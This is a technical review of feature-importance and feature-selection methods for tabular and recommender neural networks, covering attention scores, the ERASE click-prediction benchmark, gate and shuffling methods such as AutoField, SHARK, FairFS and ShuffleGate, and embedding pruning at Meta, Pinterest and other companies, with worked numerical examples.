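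Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, tested whether the FT-Transformer gives more attention to pairs of variables that are directly linked. They generated tables of ten variables in which they knew which pairs were directly linked, meaning still dependent given the other eight variables. The AUC for telling linked pairs from unlinked ones by their attention was about 0.5, no better than guessing, even with 100,000 rows. Three networks designed to learn such links did no better. BDgraph, an older statistical method, reached an AUC close to 1 on the tables with normally distributed variables, so the links there could be detected from the data.

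This result concerns links between pairs of variables, and attention could still rank variables by their importance for the outcome. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that it does in a foundation model. The study simulated tables with 50 rows and between 200 and 5,000 variables, of which three, five or seven were informative. Ranking the variables by the attention from each one to the outcome recovered the informative ones about as well as a random forest's impurity importance did. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) likewise reports that, for the TabPFN model, attention and SHAP both identified the two informative variables in a simulated table.

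The TabPFN-Wide tables are easy cases for attention because no informative variable had a redundant copy, so credit didn't have to be divided between duplicates. Kolberg and colleagues also had to switch off a default setting that groups several variables, because otherwise an attention weight wouldn't belong to any single variable. For that reason, Dubbeldam and colleagues did not include the attention of models that group variables in their comparison.

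Other developers train foundation models to produce explanations directly. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents ShapPFN, which outputs Shapley-style scores along with its predictions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a model that estimates Shapley values without access to the model it explains. The paper compares these estimates with SHAP values from ordinary trained models, so a good result means that they are close to SHAP's values, including any errors in those values.

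### From 12 categories to a thousand

Koenen and Wright fed the coded columns straight into dense layers, without learned embeddings. This matters less for integrated gradients than for plain gradients. An embedding is a linear layer on one-hot columns, so it maps a straight path between two one-hot codes to a straight path between two embeddings. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same total whether its scores are summed over the one-hot columns or over the embedding entries, while for plain gradients the two sums differ. For integrated gradients, a baseline of column averages corresponds to the average embedding, weighted by how often each category occurs.

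The number of categories matters more, and none of these simulations uses more than 12. Suppose 1,115 stores have true effects spread evenly between −1 and 1 (a variance of 0.33), the noise has variance 1, and a network learns each store's effect from that store's m rows alone. Each learned effect then has a random error with variance 1/m. Even a method that describes the network perfectly can only reach a correlation of √(0.33 / (0.33 + 1/m)) with the true effects.

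| Rows per store | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 180 | 0.99 |

A low correlation would point to a fault in the attribution method when there are 180 rows per store, as in the Rossmann sample, but an error-free method could produce a correlation of 0.7 when there are fewer than five rows per category, as in the Amazon employee records.

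## Advertising-click benchmarks: tree rankings used to choose features for a network

In a log of millions of ad views, unlike in simulated data, the true effect of each variable is unknown. Engineers who build recommender systems therefore judge a ranking by training a new network on only the top-ranked variables and checking how well it predicts clicks. ERASE, a 2024 benchmark, ran this test on eleven ranking methods and four public data sets. Four of the eleven methods rank variables with a linear model or tree ensembles, so the benchmark also shows whether a tree ranking is useful for a network with embeddings.

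Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LeAP*, later repeated the test on the same four data sets.

| Data set | Rows | Variables | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 45.9 million | 39 | click on an ad |
| Avazu | 40.4 million | 23 | click on an ad |
| AliCCP | 85.3 million | 23 | click on a product |
| MovieLens-1M | 1.0 million | 9 | film rating |

The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the network scores a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. People who work on click prediction treat a difference of 0.001 as significant. Criteo's variables are anonymous, so nobody can check a ranking of them against common sense.

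Dropping variables is useful largely because it saves memory. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AEFS*, count about 1.09 million categories in their version of Criteo. With 32 numbers per category, the embedding tables hold 34.8 million weights, compared with about 20,000 in the dense layers. Dropping a variable would free about 9% of the memory if it had 100,000 categories, but practically none if it had seven.

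### Rankings from lasso and trees

Lasso is a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes the weights of weak variables to zero. It ranks variables by the size of the remaining weights. The other three methods in this family, random forest, gradient boosting and XGBoost, rank variables by how much the splits on each one improve the fit. All four train their own model on the table, so their scores don't depend on the network that will use the variables.

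### Learned gates

A gate is a learned number that multiplies every entry of a variable's embedding. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *AutoField*, give each variable a pair of probabilities, one for selecting it and one for dropping it. The two add up to 1, and both start at 0.5. The search then works as follows:

1. The network reads all the variables, with each embedding multiplied by its gate.
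2. Batches of training rows update the network's weights.
3. Every few batches, a batch of validation rows updates the gates. Updating both on the same rows would lead to severe overfitting.
4. At the end, the K variables with the highest selection probabilities go into a new, smaller network, which trains on them.

A gate of 0.3 still passes a weakened embedding to the network, so the network used during the search differs from one without that variable. AutoField reduces this difference by adding random noise and a scaling step, which together push each gate close to 0 or 1 in any given batch.

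Guo, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *LPFS*, wanted gates that reach exactly zero, because removing a variable with a zero gate changes no prediction. Their gate is

g(x) = x² / (x² + ε)

where x is a learned number and ε shrinks during training. At ε = 0.01, an x of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.2. At ε = 0.0001, the same x gives 0.96. Only x = 0 keeps the gate shut. The slope of this function is also zero at x = 0, so a gate that closes by accident can't reopen, and a second version adds a small term that gives it a slope there.

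OptFS learns a gate for each category rather than for each variable, and AdaFS computes new gates for every row. Hu and colleagues point out that AdaFS must look up all the embeddings before weighting them, so it saves no embedding memory.

### Shuffling and SHARK's shortcut

The remaining methods score each variable by how much the loss rises when the variable's information is removed. Shuffling measures this directly, but it needs a new set of predictions for each variable, which takes a lot of computation with hundreds of variables and billions of rows. *SHARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, estimates the rise instead.

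If v is a row's embedding and v′ is the one that shuffling puts in its place, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times (v′ − v). Averaged over all the replacements that shuffling could draw, v′ becomes the mean embedding of the variable. The score for one row is therefore

score = gradient of the loss × (mean embedding − v)

summed over the embedding's entries, and the variable's score is the average over rows. One pass forward and one pass back through the network give the gradients for all the variables at once.

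Take an ad view whose site has the embedding (2, 1), with weights of 3 and −1 and a mean embedding of (0.5, 1.5). The network predicts a click with probability 0.9, and the user does click. With the usual log loss, the gradient is (0.9 − 1) × (3, −1) = (−0.3, 0.1). The step to the mean is (−1.5, 0.5), so the score, which is the dot product of the two, is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Replacing the embedding with the mean would raise the loss by about 2.8. The score is a straight-line estimate of that rise, and it can be far off when an embedding is far from the mean. *FairFS* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the biases of such scores.

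SHARK's score sums over the embedding's entries and uses the mean as its baseline, so the embedding's arbitrary axes and zero point don't affect the score. On a Kuaishou model with 180 variables, scoring took one hour, while a single round of shuffling took six.

### A quarter of the memory on Criteo

One of ERASE's comparisons limits the retrained network to a quarter of the original embedding memory. In this comparison, the random forest appears to do very badly on Criteo.

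| Ranking | Variables kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6 | 0.724 |
| AutoField | 30 | 0.800 |
| Gradient boosting | 32 | 0.800 |

ERASE attributes this to random forests favouring ID variables with many values, as in the five-predictor simulation. That explanation fits the middle column. In the version of Criteo that Hu and colleagues used, a quarter of the memory would hold about 272,000 categories. Six variables that fill this space average 45,000 categories each, compared with 8,500 for 32 variables. The six variables the forest ranks highest use up the memory budget, which leaves out the other 33 of the 39 variables.

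So the low AUC is partly due to the memory limit. When Huang and colleagues limited the number of variables instead, the forest did much better. The next table gives the AUC after retraining on the top quarter of the variables in each ranking.

| Ranking | Criteo | Avazu | AliCCP | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.801 | 0.788 | 0.660 | 0.795 |
| Lasso | 0.700 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.529 |
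| XGBoost | 0.716 | 0.709 | 0.587 | 0.734 |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| AutoField | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.649 | 0.807 |
| SHARK | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.808 |

On Criteo, the forest is now well ahead of XGBoost and only 0.011 behind AutoField. A variable with 45,000 categories takes a lot of memory to store, but it seems to be worth including when memory is not a constraint.

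### Avazu and the trouble with the explanation

On Avazu, the boosted-tree rankings performed poorly in ERASE across feature counts, while the random forest's performed well. Huang and colleagues found the same. With half the features, those chosen by the random forest and by AutoField both scored 0.7869, SHARK's scored 0.7870, and XGBoost's scored 0.7412.

This counts against the idea that a bias towards ID variables explains the forest's behaviour. If it did, the forest should have performed poorly on Avazu too. Adler and Painsky found that boosted trees have the same bias, yet gradient boosting's ranking left room for 32 variables on Criteo, so it can't have put the largest ID variables at the top.

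The size of the data probably matters. Avazu has 40 million rows and, by Hu and colleagues' count, about two million categories. Even if one variable held all the categories, it would average 20 rows per category, and separating them all at the top of a tree would remove about 5% of the impurity by chance. The variable with 20 categories in Strobl and colleagues' 120 rows would remove 16%. In a dataset as large as Avazu, tree rankings can favor ID variables because those variables predict clicks.

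For the boosted trees, one possible reason is that each split usually compares all the variables. As in the seven-segment example, a variable can then rank lower when a stronger one carries much the same information. Nobody seems to have tested this on Avazu.

MovieLens is the one data set where XGBoost beat the forest, with both half and a quarter of the variables. Here the original explanation may well be right. Huang and colleagues built a network up one variable at a time:

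| Variables | AUC |
|---|---|
| Film title | 0.7336 |
| + user ID | 0.8073 |
| + genres | 0.8105 |
| + film ID, added to those three | 0.8099 |
| + time of the rating, added to those three | 0.7938 |

The time of the rating has a huge number of values, and including it makes predictions clearly worse. A forest biased toward variables with many values would rank it too high.

### Which rankings agree

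ERASE also reports rank correlations between the methods. Methods agree mostly with others in their own family, and gates and shuffling differ the most. Agreement within a family is weak evidence that a ranking is right, because methods that define importance the same way share the errors of that definition. It also doesn't guarantee similar results after retraining, as with the forest and XGBoost on Avazu.

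An invented example with three columns is enough to make gates and shuffling disagree. Suppose a film's rating is m + 0.6h, where m is the film's appeal and h is the effect of the hour. The two are independent and each has variance 1. Film ID and title both identify the film, so either column alone supplies m. The trained network happens to take half of m from each of these columns, and 0.6h from the hour.

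Shuffling a column raises the squared error by twice the square of the column's weight. The increase is 0.5 for film ID, 0.5 for title and 0.72 for hour, so hour ranks first.

If each of the three columns has a gate set to 0.5, as at the start of AutoField, half of the film's effect is missing from the prediction. Opening either film gate restores some of it. The error falls at a rate of 0.5 as either film gate opens and 0.36 as the hour gate opens, so the two film columns rank above the hour column.

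The next table shows the error after retraining on what each method keeps.

| Columns kept | Shuffling keeps | Error | Gates keep | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hour and one film column | 0 | both film columns | 0.36 |
| 1 | hour | 1 | one film column | 0.36 |

Shuffling tests each column while all the others are present. This finds the most dispensable column, since a network that has the title can do without the film ID, but it undervalues both copies of the most useful information. Gates weaken all the columns together, so the shared information is lost and both copies look valuable. They find the best single column, but then rank its duplicate second, even though it adds little. In a real search the network's weights change along with the gates, so this is only the initial tendency.

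The pattern is weak in the real data. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, AutoField beat SHARK by about 0.002 on both Criteo and AliCCP with a quarter of the variables. With half, the two tied on Criteo and SHARK was ahead on AliCCP. On Avazu, however, SHARK was ahead even with a quarter.

SHARK also partly corrects for duplicates by removing the lowest-scoring variable, training the network a little more on a small sample of rows, and scoring the remaining variables again. In the example, it would drop the title first. The updated network would then take all of m from the film ID, whose shuffling score would rise to 2, and hour would be dropped next. Scoring all the variables once and keeping the top K omits this retraining and rescoring.

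### Good for selection, not a description of the network

The shuffling scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.72 correctly describe the trained network, whose performance would drop more if the hour were shuffled than if the title were. A ranking can therefore accurately describe what one network relied on and still lead to a poor new network when it is used to choose a single column.

A ranking can also select variables well without describing a network's reliance on them. The forest's ranking on Avazu comes from trees trained without embeddings, before there was a network to describe, but it selects variables about as well as SHARK does when half of them are kept. ERASE measures whether a new network can do well with the chosen variables.

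ERASE also reports significant gains from feature selection on private industrial data and on a commercial platform. These gains support selecting features, but they don't show which features any one network was using.

### Later comparisons

A year later, members of the ERASE team ran a similar comparison in *SELF* (Jia, Du and colleagues, 2025). They used MovieLens, AliCCP and KuaiRand (a short-video data set with 96 variables) and averaged three runs per method.

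| Ranking | MovieLens | AliCCP | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.7885 | 0.6180 | 0.7795 |
| Random forest | 0.7887 | 0.6191 | 0.7799 |
| XGBoost | 0.8008 | 0.6187 | 0.7799 |
| AutoField | 0.8032 | 0.6192 | 0.7800 |
| Shuffling | 0.7885 | 0.6194 | 0.7798 |

On AliCCP and KuaiRand, the AUCs from the four rankings are within 0.001 of one another, a difference the field considers negligible. On MovieLens, XGBoost came close to AutoField, and shuffling did no better than using all the variables. These AUCs shouldn't be compared with those of Huang and colleagues, whose network scored 0.660 on AliCCP with all the variables.

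MovieLens also has a real example of the duplicate film columns. The gates of LPFS ranked film ID first and title third, and removing the title improved the result significantly. Jia and colleagues' own method first prompts several large language models to pick variables one by one from their names and descriptions. One model's output described the title as probably highly correlated with the film ID, and the title came last in the final ranking. A model can identify this kind of redundancy without seeing the data when the columns have readable names, which Criteo's don't.

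The choice of method matters less when most of the variables are kept. Wang and colleagues tested shuffling and AutoField on Avazu with a network called DeepFM. With all variables kept, the AUC was 0.7929. Dropping about one variable in 24 gave 0.7931 with shuffling and 0.7929 with AutoField. They note that the remaining variables can make up for a bad choice because their information overlaps. Hu and colleagues likewise cite three replications in which AutoField removed up to half the variables without significantly improving AUC. In those cases the benefit is a smaller model, which may be all a company wants.

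Gate-based methods also differ in performance. *Light-FMP* (2026) reports AUCs on MovieLens of 0.805 for AutoField but only about 0.718 for both OptFS and AdaFS, with half the features pruned. That gap is far larger than most gaps between families of methods, though OptFS and AdaFS were not designed to select whole variables.

Nearly all of these numbers come from people with a method to promote. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) examined 28 studies of filter methods, which score variables without training a predictive model. On average, the new methods beat all their chosen baselines on 78% of the data sets. Filters are a different family of methods, but their developers have the same incentive. Even the ERASE benchmark's team overlaps with the creators of three of the eleven methods, AutoField, AdaFS and SFS.

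Limited tuning may affect tree rankings most. Ebiele and colleagues criticise an earlier study that used forests and XGBoost to choose inputs for neural networks, for tuning the trees over a narrower range than previous work had. Jia and colleagues list a single setting for each tree method, with 100 trees for the forest and a maximum depth of six for XGBoost. Nobody knows how much of the gap to AutoField would remain if the forest were properly tuned.

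## Feature scoring in recommenders that run in production

Researchers using the click benchmarks test a ranking by retraining a network on old logs. A company that runs a recommender can also try the smaller network on live users. It benefits directly from good scores because every variable it keeps uses memory and computing time. In 2026, engineers at Huawei and Meta published accounts of how they score variables for this purpose.

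### Three errors in scores taken from a network

Wang and colleagues, from Huawei and the University of Science and Technology of China, name three errors that their method, FairFS, is meant to correct.

Layer bias affects gates because the next layer multiplies the gated embedding by its own weights. After that layer, a variable with a gate of 0.2 and weights of 10 has twice the strength of one with a gate of 1 and weights of 1. In a network trained on Criteo, the sizes of the gates did not match the strengths of the variables after the first layer.

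Baseline bias affects scores that replace an embedding with a reference vector, such as SHARK's, which uses the mean. On Criteo, a trained network outputs 0.293 when given the mean embeddings. Wang and colleagues prefer a baseline that gives an output of 0.5, where the network favours neither a click nor a non-click. They argue that with the mean as the baseline, the method treats rows that look like typical non-clicks as uninformative and so overstates the role of clicks.

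Only about a quarter of Criteo's rows are clicks, which weakens this argument. A network with no information about an ad should predict about 0.25. Predicting 0.25 for every row gives an average log loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5. An output of 0.293 is therefore close to the no-information prediction, and an output of 0.5 strongly suggests a click. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare clicks shift the boundary, but they assume balanced data to simplify the derivation.

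Approximation bias comes from using a single gradient to estimate a large change. Their example is a loss of x² + 3, with zero as the baseline. At x = 3 the loss is 12, and at x = 0 it is 3, so the true change is 9. The gradient at x = 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives 18, twice the correct answer. (In this toy loss the variable does harm, since removing it lowers the loss. Only the size of the error matters here.)

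### Averaging gradients along a path

FairFS replaces the single gradient with the average of several, taken at equally spaced points from the actual embedding to the baseline:

importance = (embedding − baseline) × average gradient of the loss

The next table applies this to their example and to a more sharply curved loss, x³, again starting from x = 3.

| Points averaged | Loss x² + 3 | Loss x³ |
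|---|---|---|
| 1 (the actual input only) | 18 | 81 |
| 2 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 29.7 |
| 21 | 9 | 27.7 |
| True change | 9 | 27 |

Two points are enough for x² + 3 because its gradient changes at a constant rate. The gradient of a network's loss changes less regularly, and the AUC after feature selection rose almost steadily as Wang and colleagues increased the number of steps from zero to 40.

This method applies integrated gradients to the loss instead of the prediction, so with enough integration points, all the variables' scores add up to the difference in loss between the baseline and the actual row.

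Wang and colleagues define importance as the change in loss when one variable moves to its baseline and the others stay fixed, but their pseudocode moves all the embeddings together. If the loss is x × y, with both variables at 3 and both baselines at zero, replacing either variable alone changes the loss by 9. Moving both together gives each a score of 4.5, however many points the method uses. Using more points removes the error from curvature, but the result still differs from a one-at-a-time replacement whenever variables interact.

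To counter layer bias, FairFS also adds the importance scores to the training loss as a penalty, so that the network relies on fewer variables. The penalty uses the one-point version of the scores, which takes less computation. The best penalty strengths were between 0 and 0.01, the bottom of the range tested, so most of the benefit probably comes from the averaging.

### A baseline for each row

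Wang and colleagues require a baseline to give a neutral network output and to lie close to the row's own embeddings, so that the gradient estimate stays accurate. They show that, for a simplified two-layer network, these requirements lead to a different baseline for every row. Finding each baseline exactly would take repeated calculation, so FairFS approximates it by replacing each variable's embedding with the average of all the embeddings in the row.

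If a row contains the site embedding (2, 1) and the device embedding (0, 3), the baseline for both is their average, (1, 2). This is an odd baseline because the first entry of a site embedding need not correspond to the first entry of a device embedding. Applying the mixing matrix from the Rossmann example to the site table alone changes (2, 1) to (3, 1) and the site's weights from 3 and −1 to 3 and −4. Predictions stay the same, but the baseline becomes (1.5, 2), and the site's contribution relative to it rises from 4 to 8.5. The problem is smaller in networks such as DeepFM, which multiply the embeddings of different variables entry by entry and so tie their axes together.

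On Criteo, the shortcut matched the other baselines when many variables remained and did better when few remained. The zero vector's output was also close to 0.5, so a neutral output alone can't explain the shortcut's advantage over zero.

*Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes moving ad ranking at the delivery company DoorDash from boosted trees to a neural network. Li and colleagues ranked the network's variables by integrated gradients, by replacing each variable with a fixed value, and by shuffling, then retrained on the top 15 to 100 variables in each ranking. The networks trained on the shuffling ranking came closest to the AUC of the full network. Li and colleagues suggest this is because shuffling doesn't require choosing a reference vector, but they did not test that explanation.

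### Offline gains and a week of live ads

FairFS's gains on public data are small. The table shows AUCs for DeepFM.

| Variables chosen by | Criteo | Avazu |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.8071 | 0.7929 |
| Shuffling | 0.8076 | 0.7931 |
| AutoField | 0.8072 | 0.7929 |
| FairFS | 0.8086 | 0.7932 |

On Criteo, FairFS is ahead of shuffling by 0.001, the smallest difference the field treats as meaningful. On Avazu it is ahead by 0.0001, though it used 20 of the 24 variables and shuffling used 23. Across four network designs and three data sets, the largest relative gains were between 0.20% and 0.35%, and FairFS was not ahead in every comparison.

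The live test ran for one week on an ad platform with more than 100 million users. One group of users saw ads ranked by a network with the variables FairFS selected, and a control group saw ads ranked with the variables AutoField selected. Each group received 5% of the traffic.

| Prediction task | Variables FairFS removed | Revenue per thousand impressions | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 23% | +1.35% | −20% |
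| Purchases and other conversions | 40% | unchanged | −5.4% |

The results favour FairFS over AutoField on this platform, but they don't show what either method gained over keeping every variable. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for the 1.35%, and a week is a short time to measure ad revenue, which varies from day to day. They also don't report how many variables AutoField kept, so the faster responses could come from keeping fewer variables rather than from ranking them better. The platform did adopt FairFS as its standard method.

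### Deciding how far to shrink each table at Meta

In *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models*, Khazane, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) at Meta used importance scores to decide how much memory to give each variable. Their three models have 423, 555 and 1,012 categorical variables, and the embedding tables take up most of the memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the models.

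An existing technique shrinks embedding tables during training by counting how often each category occurs, keeping separate rows for the frequent ones and making the rest share a single row. Someone still has to decide how far to shrink each table, and the usual rule shrinks the largest tables the most. Khazane and colleagues instead shrink the tables of the least important variables the most.

The engineers score each variable by shuffling its values within a batch, then use a logarithmic scale to convert each score into the share of the variable's embedding rows to cut. If importance runs from 0.00001 to 0.1 and they allow cuts of 10% to 50%, a variable with an importance of 0.01 loses 20% of its rows, and one with an importance of 0.0001 loses 40%.

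The accuracy measure is normalised entropy, the log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate. Lower is better, and Meta counts a relative change of 0.02% as significant. The table compares the two rules at their most aggressive settings and shows the change in loss relative to an unpruned model.

| Variables in the model | Memory saved, size rule | Memory saved, importance | Change in loss, size rule | Change in loss, importance |
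|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 25% | 28.4% | +2.2% | +1.4% |
| 1,012 | 28% | 32% | −0.039% | −0.059% |
| 423 | 32.3% | 35.0% | +0.025% | +0.017% |

The importance rule saved more memory and gave a lower loss in all three models. In the second and third models, the difference in loss between the rules is only 0.020 percentage points, which is at Meta's threshold for significance, and 0.008, which is below it. The difference is clear in the first model, but even the better rule increased its loss by 70 times the significant amount. The paper's headline figures of 32% to 51% better accuracy are ratios of these small differences.

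On one model that Meta retrains often, smaller embedding tables let engineers cut the number of GPUs from 112 to 80, and each remaining GPU processed 8% more examples per second.

Anyone can check only one part of this, a test on a public Criteo data set with Meta's open-source recommendation network.

| Memory removed | Training batches | AUC, importance | AUC, size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0.6395 | 0.6176 |
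| 50% | 1,000 | 0.6920 | 0.6851 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.6268 | 0.6223 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 0.6932 | 0.6932 |

In the longer runs, the advantage from importance scores shrinks from 0.022 to 0.007 at one level of pruning and from 0.0045 to almost nothing at the other. Even these runs took only about two minutes, so the networks had barely started to learn. Importance scores seem to help a network learn faster early on, but the test doesn't show whether any advantage remains after full training.

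### What the scores cost

Khazane and colleagues sampled 4,096 examples from each of 256 batches per day of training data, about a million rows. Scoring took 45 to 97 minutes per model and added 4% to 11% to the training time. The increase was largest for the model with 1,012 variables, which also had the shortest training run, at 12 hours.

Pinterest scores the variables in its models every day with FORTE (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest's older software loaded the data and the model again for each variable. FORTE loads them once and keeps a shuffled copy of every batch in memory. To test a variable, it takes that variable's values from the shuffled copy and everything else from the original. On three million rows, each extra variable takes 41 seconds instead of 45 minutes.

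To find out how often they need to repeat the shuffle, the engineers shuffled 381 groups of variables ten times each on 150,000 rows and compared the ranking from each shuffle with the average of the other nine. The median rank correlation was between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the outcome and the accuracy measure. Ten shuffles of 15,000 rows agreed less well with a larger reference run than one shuffle of 150,000 rows, which takes the same computation. Repeating a shuffle averages out the randomness of the shuffle, but reducing the randomness from which users are in the sample requires more rows.

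### How stable the scores are

Khazane and colleagues compared scores across retraining intervals of one and two months, looking at the 100 most important variables.

| Variables in the model | Rank correlation, one month | Top 100 changed, one month | Rank correlation, two months | Top 100 changed, two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 0.90 | 9.5% | 0.78 | 21.2% |
| 1,012 | 0.85 | 11.8% | 0.67 | 34.1% |
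| 423 | 0.92 | 8.9% | 0.81 | 20.5% |

They consider this stable enough because companies retrain such models more often than once a month. However, the table covers Shapley sampling scores for the top 100 variables, while the pruning used shuffling scores and depends mostly on the bottom of the ranking, where scores are small and close together. Arun and colleagues nominate a variable for removal only if it stays near the bottom over a period, because a single day's rank can be misleading.

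Pairs of variables can also swap places even when the correlation for the whole list is high. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when variables are correlated, no ranking can reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair at once. This is because, as with the store and state networks, models can make the same forecasts using different columns. Averaging the scores of many retrained models gives stable results but leaves interchangeable variables tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which for Meta's 555-variable model would mean 25 runs of 38 hours.

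### Shuffling or Shapley sampling

Khazane and colleagues tried shuffling and Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the variables, on the 555-variable model. Pruning by shuffling scores gave better accuracy on new data and varied less between runs, so they used only shuffling for the other two models. They suspect that Shapley sampling needed far more batches than they gave it. If so, the result reflects their limited computing budget rather than a difference between the two definitions of importance.

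In *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models*, another team at Meta (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2026) warns that shuffling underrates correlated variables, as it did the two film columns. Their ad-ranking system fills part of each model's quota of variables from a shuffling ranking and part from Shapley rankings. They report an average loss reduction of 0.31% across seven models, but those experiments varied how many variables of each type a model uses and kept the mixture of rankings fixed. They have not yet tested whether the mixture beats shuffling alone.

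### Learning the shuffle during training

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ShuffleGate*, combine gates with shuffling. Their method, developed at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, gives each variable a gate g between 0 and 1 and feeds the network a blend:

blend = g × real embedding + (1 − g) × shuffled embedding

If the gate is 0.9, the real embedding is (2, 1) and the shuffled one is (−1, 2), the network receives 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, 2) = (1.7, 1.1). A penalty of α × g pushes every gate towards zero. If the network can do without the variable, its gate closes, because the shuffled values do no harm. The network can't cancel the gate by enlarging its weights, as it could if the gate only scaled the embedding towards zero, because larger weights enlarge the shuffled part too.

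For a linear model with squared error, the gate's final value can be calculated from the shuffling score. If fully shuffling a variable raises the error by c, a gate open to g raises it by c × (1 − g)². The sum of the error and the penalty is smallest at g = 1 − α/(2c), or at zero if c is below α/2.

| Shuffling score c | Gate |
|---|---|
| 0.5α | 0 |
| α | 0.5 |
| 2α | 0.75 |
| 5α | 0.9 |

This contradicts a proof in the paper that any variable with a score above α ends up with a gate of 1. The proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which isn't valid. Gates separate useful variables from useless ones, but weak variables can end up with gates between 0 and 1. On MovieLens, the gates were 0.995 for title, 0.941 for user ID, 0.757 for genre and close to zero for the rest.

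One of those closed gates belonged to the film ID, which duplicates the title. A gate near zero therefore means that this network can do without the variable, but it doesn't measure how much information the variable holds.

ShuffleGate scored Criteo's 39 variables in 501 seconds, compared with 7,492 for SHARK. A network retrained on a quarter of the variables, chosen by ShuffleGate, reached an AUC of 0.784, about 0.01 higher than with those chosen by AutoField or SHARK. On one of Bilibili's ranking services, engineers removed more than 60% of the variables, which made predictions over 20% faster. In a six-month live test, the main business measures stayed within 0.1% of the original model's.

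The same team found that this approach can underrate variables that are mostly empty. In *LeAP*, Huang and colleagues point out that if 99% of rows hold a default value, shuffling mostly replaces one default with another. Only about 2% of rows change, so the score is low even if the variable matters a great deal in those rows. They correct for this by scaling each gate's penalty by the average distance between real and shuffled embeddings, so a mostly empty variable gets a small penalty and a long embedding gets a large one.

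The scaled penalty let the team remove about 3,600 of the more than 12,000 inputs (embedding entries and other numbers) to a Bilibili search model without a measurable loss. Removing the same number with an equal penalty for every gate lowered AUC, calculated within groups, by 0.02. Ordinary shuffling did worse than either, but it used only 1% of the data.

### From single scores to sets and single predictions

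Scores for individual groups of variables don't always predict the effect of shuffling those groups together. Arun and colleagues selected 189 groups of variables at Pinterest that looked unnecessary or even harmful, because shuffling any one of them did not lower the AUC for predicting whether a user opens an image. The individual changes in AUC added up to a gain of 6.6%, but shuffling all the groups together gave a gain of only 3.1%. For predicting clicks through to a website, the same joint shuffle lowered a second accuracy measure by 3.8%.

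Pinterest therefore tests whole sets of variables together, retrains the model without them and then runs a live experiment. For a search model with 111 variables, the engineers tried removing 32, 48 and 59. All three sets passed every offline check, but in the live test, removing 59 worsened a measure that Pinterest monitors as a safeguard, so the company removed 48.

These experiments show that a ranking is good enough for pruning features, usually on one company's private data. They don't explain why a user saw a particular ad. An average over a million rows can rank a feature near the bottom even though that feature determines the outcome for the few users who have a value for it.

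FairFS and SHARK calculate a score for each row before averaging, but that score describes the prediction's error rather than the prediction itself. In the earlier SHARK example, the network predicted a click with probability 0.9, and the site's score was 0.5 because the user clicked. If the user had not clicked, the score would have been −4.5, even though the network would have made the same prediction from the same inputs.
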